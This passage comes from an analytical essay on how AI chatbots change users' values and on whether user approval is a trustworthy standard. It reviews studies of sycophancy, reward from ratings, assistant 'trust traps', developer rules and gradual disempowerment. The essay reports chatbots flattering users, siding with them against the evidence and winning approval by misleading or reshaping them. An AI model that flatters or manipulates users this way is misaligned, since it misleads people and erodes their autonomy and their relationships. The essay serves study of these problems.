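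Final preferences matter for chatbots because developers commonly train them on people's judgments of finished replies. A reply can then score well by persuading or flattering the person who rates it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people.

The last standard in the table is the most cautious. A programme that brought clean water to the women near Mahabubnagar would probably pass, because they would have preferred it to no programme both before and after they learned how dirty water was harming them. A programme that taught a devoted wife to value independence would fail if her original preferences rated it worse than being left alone. The standard therefore works well in easy cases like the first, but in harder ones it protects existing preferences, including those shaped by deprivation.

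Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if we keep the numbers but change the story, for example so that the AI leads him out of a conspiracy theory instead of into one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Most of us approve of that because we think the theories are false. Nussbaum made much the same point about the SEWA videos.

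### Limits on how far an AI may change people

If no set of preferences is always the right standard, developers could instead limit how an AI changes people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes five limits. An AI should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values or make their factual beliefs less accurate. The change should be one that people endorse when they look back, and it should not be too large or too fast. When it is unclear what people want, the AI should keep their options open.

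The rule about looking back uses the preferences people have at the end, so the dance-music service could easily satisfy it. Preventing such a shift in taste therefore depends mostly on the limit on the size of the change. Kanwal and Tran measure the change by adding up, over time, the distance between people's actual preferences and those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If the distance between the listener's old and new tastes is 1, nine periods with the new tastes add up to 9. A limit of 3 would rule out the full change but allow one that went a third of the way.

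Somebody still has to choose the limit and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system the baseline might be a human tutor, who would also change what a pupil wants. They admit that minimal intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Deprivation raises the same difficulty. A strict limit on influence might stop an AI from encouraging Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, to think she deserved a promotion, though the rule about factual beliefs would at least let it tell her what the men earned.

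Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more worried about assistants that keep people as they are. In their mathematical model, each user has a personal assistant that keeps a record of the user's values. The assistant updates the record as the user changes, but the record always lags behind, and relying on the assistant pulls the user back towards the recorded values. Users also learn from their surroundings, copy their neighbours and change a little at random.

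A simplified version, without the neighbours and the random changes, shows how this can slow people down. Suppose the values that best suit people's circumstances move by 0.01 each period, and a user closes a fifth of the gap between those values and her own. Without an assistant, her values end up lagging 0.05 behind the best ones. Now suppose an assistant pulls her values 30 per cent of the way back towards its record of them each period, and closes a tenth of the gap between the record and her actual values. Her lag grows to 0.20. In general, the assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of its pull and λ is the rate at which it updates the record.

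The user may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, people use an assistant more when its record closely matches their current values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "trust trap" and recommend assistants that adapt as people and societies change.

Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that some set of values best suits each environment, and they measure how well people do partly by how close their values are to that set. By this measure, a dissident in an unjust society does badly. The researchers say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral duty. But anyone who uses the model to call a particular case of lock-in harmful has to decide which changes people ought to keep up with.

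This kind of assistant is more like a conservative village than the music service. The assistant reminds people of what they used to value, and they may be grateful for that, whereas the music service gains their approval by changing them. So users may approve of an AI whether it has changed them too much or too little.

### Whether users approve of what is good for them

Researchers have mostly studied this question through sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with people and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of Reddit cases where other readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong.

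In one of their experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a version that flattered them came away about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right than those who talked to one that did not. They were also about 10 per cent less inclined to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that they rated the quality of its replies about 9 per cent higher.

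Nobody knows who was right in these quarrels, so some participants may have been justified in growing more confident. But the flattering chatbot was designed to take the user's side, so its support was poor evidence that the user was right.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people advice about an imaginary quarrel and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to how much flattering replies affected the participants. But the label disclosed less than the disclosure test for approval requires, because nobody told them that the adviser would have agreed with them whatever they had done.

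The comparison replies in that experiment agreed with the Reddit readers that the person was in the wrong, so part of the difference may be due to the criticism rather than the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it for three weeks.

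By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. However, Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one had no significant effect on people's intellectual humility, their emotional well-being, how much time they spent with others or how well they felt others understood them. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. These results make it harder to argue that flattery does ordinary users serious harm, at least within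 three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to. Most, 54.6 per cent, chose the flattering one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

This resembles Mill's comparison test, since everyone had tried all the options. But they had tried each for only three turns, too few for a user to notice slower effects, such as that she had stopped confiding in her sister. Their choice is good evidence of which conversation they found most pleasant. It may also have been sensible, since people often want sympathy more than advice.

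*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that users had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. It used another Claude model to look for conversations that might lead users to believe false things, make value judgments that were not really their own or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

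In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. The pattern held across topics, so it can't be explained only by people rating personal conversations more generously than failed code. But only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed a problem. Approval was again above average when a conversation showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief. Most of these users went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some of these users said of the message that "it wasn't me". Their ratings were low partly because the researchers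 often relied on expressions of regret to identify such cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of conversations mislead the user, and that users approve of 75 per cent of those and 70 per cent of the rest. A user's approval then raises the chance that the conversation was misleading from 5 to about 5.3 per cent, which is far too small a change to judge a single conversation by. But a developer who trained a chatbot on millions of these ratings would be rewarding misleading replies slightly more than honest ones.

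Instead of training on raw ratings, many developers use a preference model, which is software trained to predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers. Picking the replies that the model scored highest barely changed the share of risky ones.

### Approval in developers' own rules

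Developers have begun to look for a better standard than immediate approval. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. This standard works well for a shopkeeper who asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming. She can weigh the time she saves against the skill she doesn't learn, and Claude has probably had little influence on how she values either.

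The constitution's standard of endorsement on reflection is better than a thumbs-up, but it is hard to apply to a lonely man who has confided in a chatbot every evening for two years. After careful thought, he may sincerely say that he prefers the chatbot to the friends he used to see. But the conversations may have changed what he expects from friendship. If we ask instead what he would have said two years ago, we may hold him to an ignorant prejudice against chatbots. To apply the standard, someone has to decide which of these two judgments counts.

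OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for how models behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced that the document had been reorganised around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to what people intend. Within limits OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and should usually take people's instructions as the best guide to what that is. This lets a model consider more than a user's latest request. But if using the model changes people's values, it will be serving values it helped to form.

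Williams's rule about power that produces its own acceptance suggests that developers should not count users' approval in a product's favour if the product would have won that approval however badly it served them. Developers could check for this by asking people, before they start using the product, which changes in themselves they would welcome, and asking again a year later. They would also need a comparison group without the product, because people change anyway. If users had said they wanted to become more patient with their families but became less patient than the comparison group, their satisfaction would be a poor defence of the product.

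### Culture that AI makes and selects

People also get values from one another and from stories, jokes and news, which AI increasingly helps to produce. Jan Kulveit and colleagues consider where this might lead in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In Sharma and colleagues' summary, they argue that AI will outcompete people at more and more kinds of work, including making culturally important things. As the economy and culture come to depend less on people, they argue, people will find it harder to keep either in line with human values.

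Until now, a song or custom could survive only if people were willing to sing or practise it, so its survival has been some evidence in its favour. The worry is that AI systems could remove this check. If they wrote most stories, chose which ones people saw and summarised them for other AI systems, a story could spread widely with much less human effort or enthusiasm.

One objection is that companies will still need human customers, so unpopular stories will fail. This is probably true, but it protects people only as far as their approval reflects their interests. A stronger objection is that people may use AI to widen their choices. A girl in a strict village could ask a chatbot how women live elsewhere and learn more than cable television would have shown her. People may also keep preferring songs and stories by other people, just as they still watch human chess players even though computers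 play better.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions is a forecast, and Sharma and colleagues' evidence does not test it because it comes from single conversations. Sharma and colleagues do suggest how such conversations could lead to institutional change. People who let AI write and decide for them may outcompete people who do not, even if the results express their values less well. A manager who lets a chatbot write all her staff's appraisals may finish more than a colleague who thinks about each person. If the firm rewards speed, her way of judging people will spread whether or not she agrees with what the chatbot wrote.

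### How this differs from growing up in a culture

The most obvious difference between a chatbot's influence and an upbringing is speed. An upbringing takes years, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that where people looked for advice changed within three weeks. Within a day, a developer can also change how a chatbot talks to millions of people. A fast change is easier to notice than a slow one, and adults who remember life before it can compare that with life after it. Children who grow up with chatbots will not be able to make this comparison.

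AI can also influence each person differently. People who dislike a custom can discover that others dislike it too, as the women of the Combahee River Collective did. But a chatbot may privately flatter two users about different quarrels, and they may never learn that it flatters everyone. If the same model is behind both conversations, the users' approval is no more independent than that of two villagers with the same teacher.

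A developer also chooses what to train an AI system for, whereas nobody chose a single goal for a culture. Critics can therefore ask a company to change that goal, for example by no longer rewarding long-term engagement. For AI, training on approval answers Rosen's challenge to theorists of ideology to name a mechanism. It strengthens whatever behaviour people approve of, including behaviour that wins approval by changing them.

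Researchers can run experiments on AI that they could never run on an upbringing. They can assign people at random to different chatbots, or give two chatbots the same question and compare the answers. Outsiders can do only part of this without a company's help, though. Cheng and colleagues could build their own flattering chatbot, but the study of real conversations with Claude depended on data that Anthropic holds.

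Experiments can show how much a product has changed people, but not whether the change was good for them. Suppose a trial finds that an assistant has made religious users less devout, and that they now argue more with their parents and are glad of the change. Their parents will say the assistant has led them astray, while the users will say it has taught them to think. If the assistant also satisfies all their new wants, the users are in much the same position as the members of Pettigrew's self-satisfying society. The trial can rule out some explanations, for example by showing that the assistant told them nothing false. But to decide whether they are better off, we would still need a view about what devotion and independence are worth.
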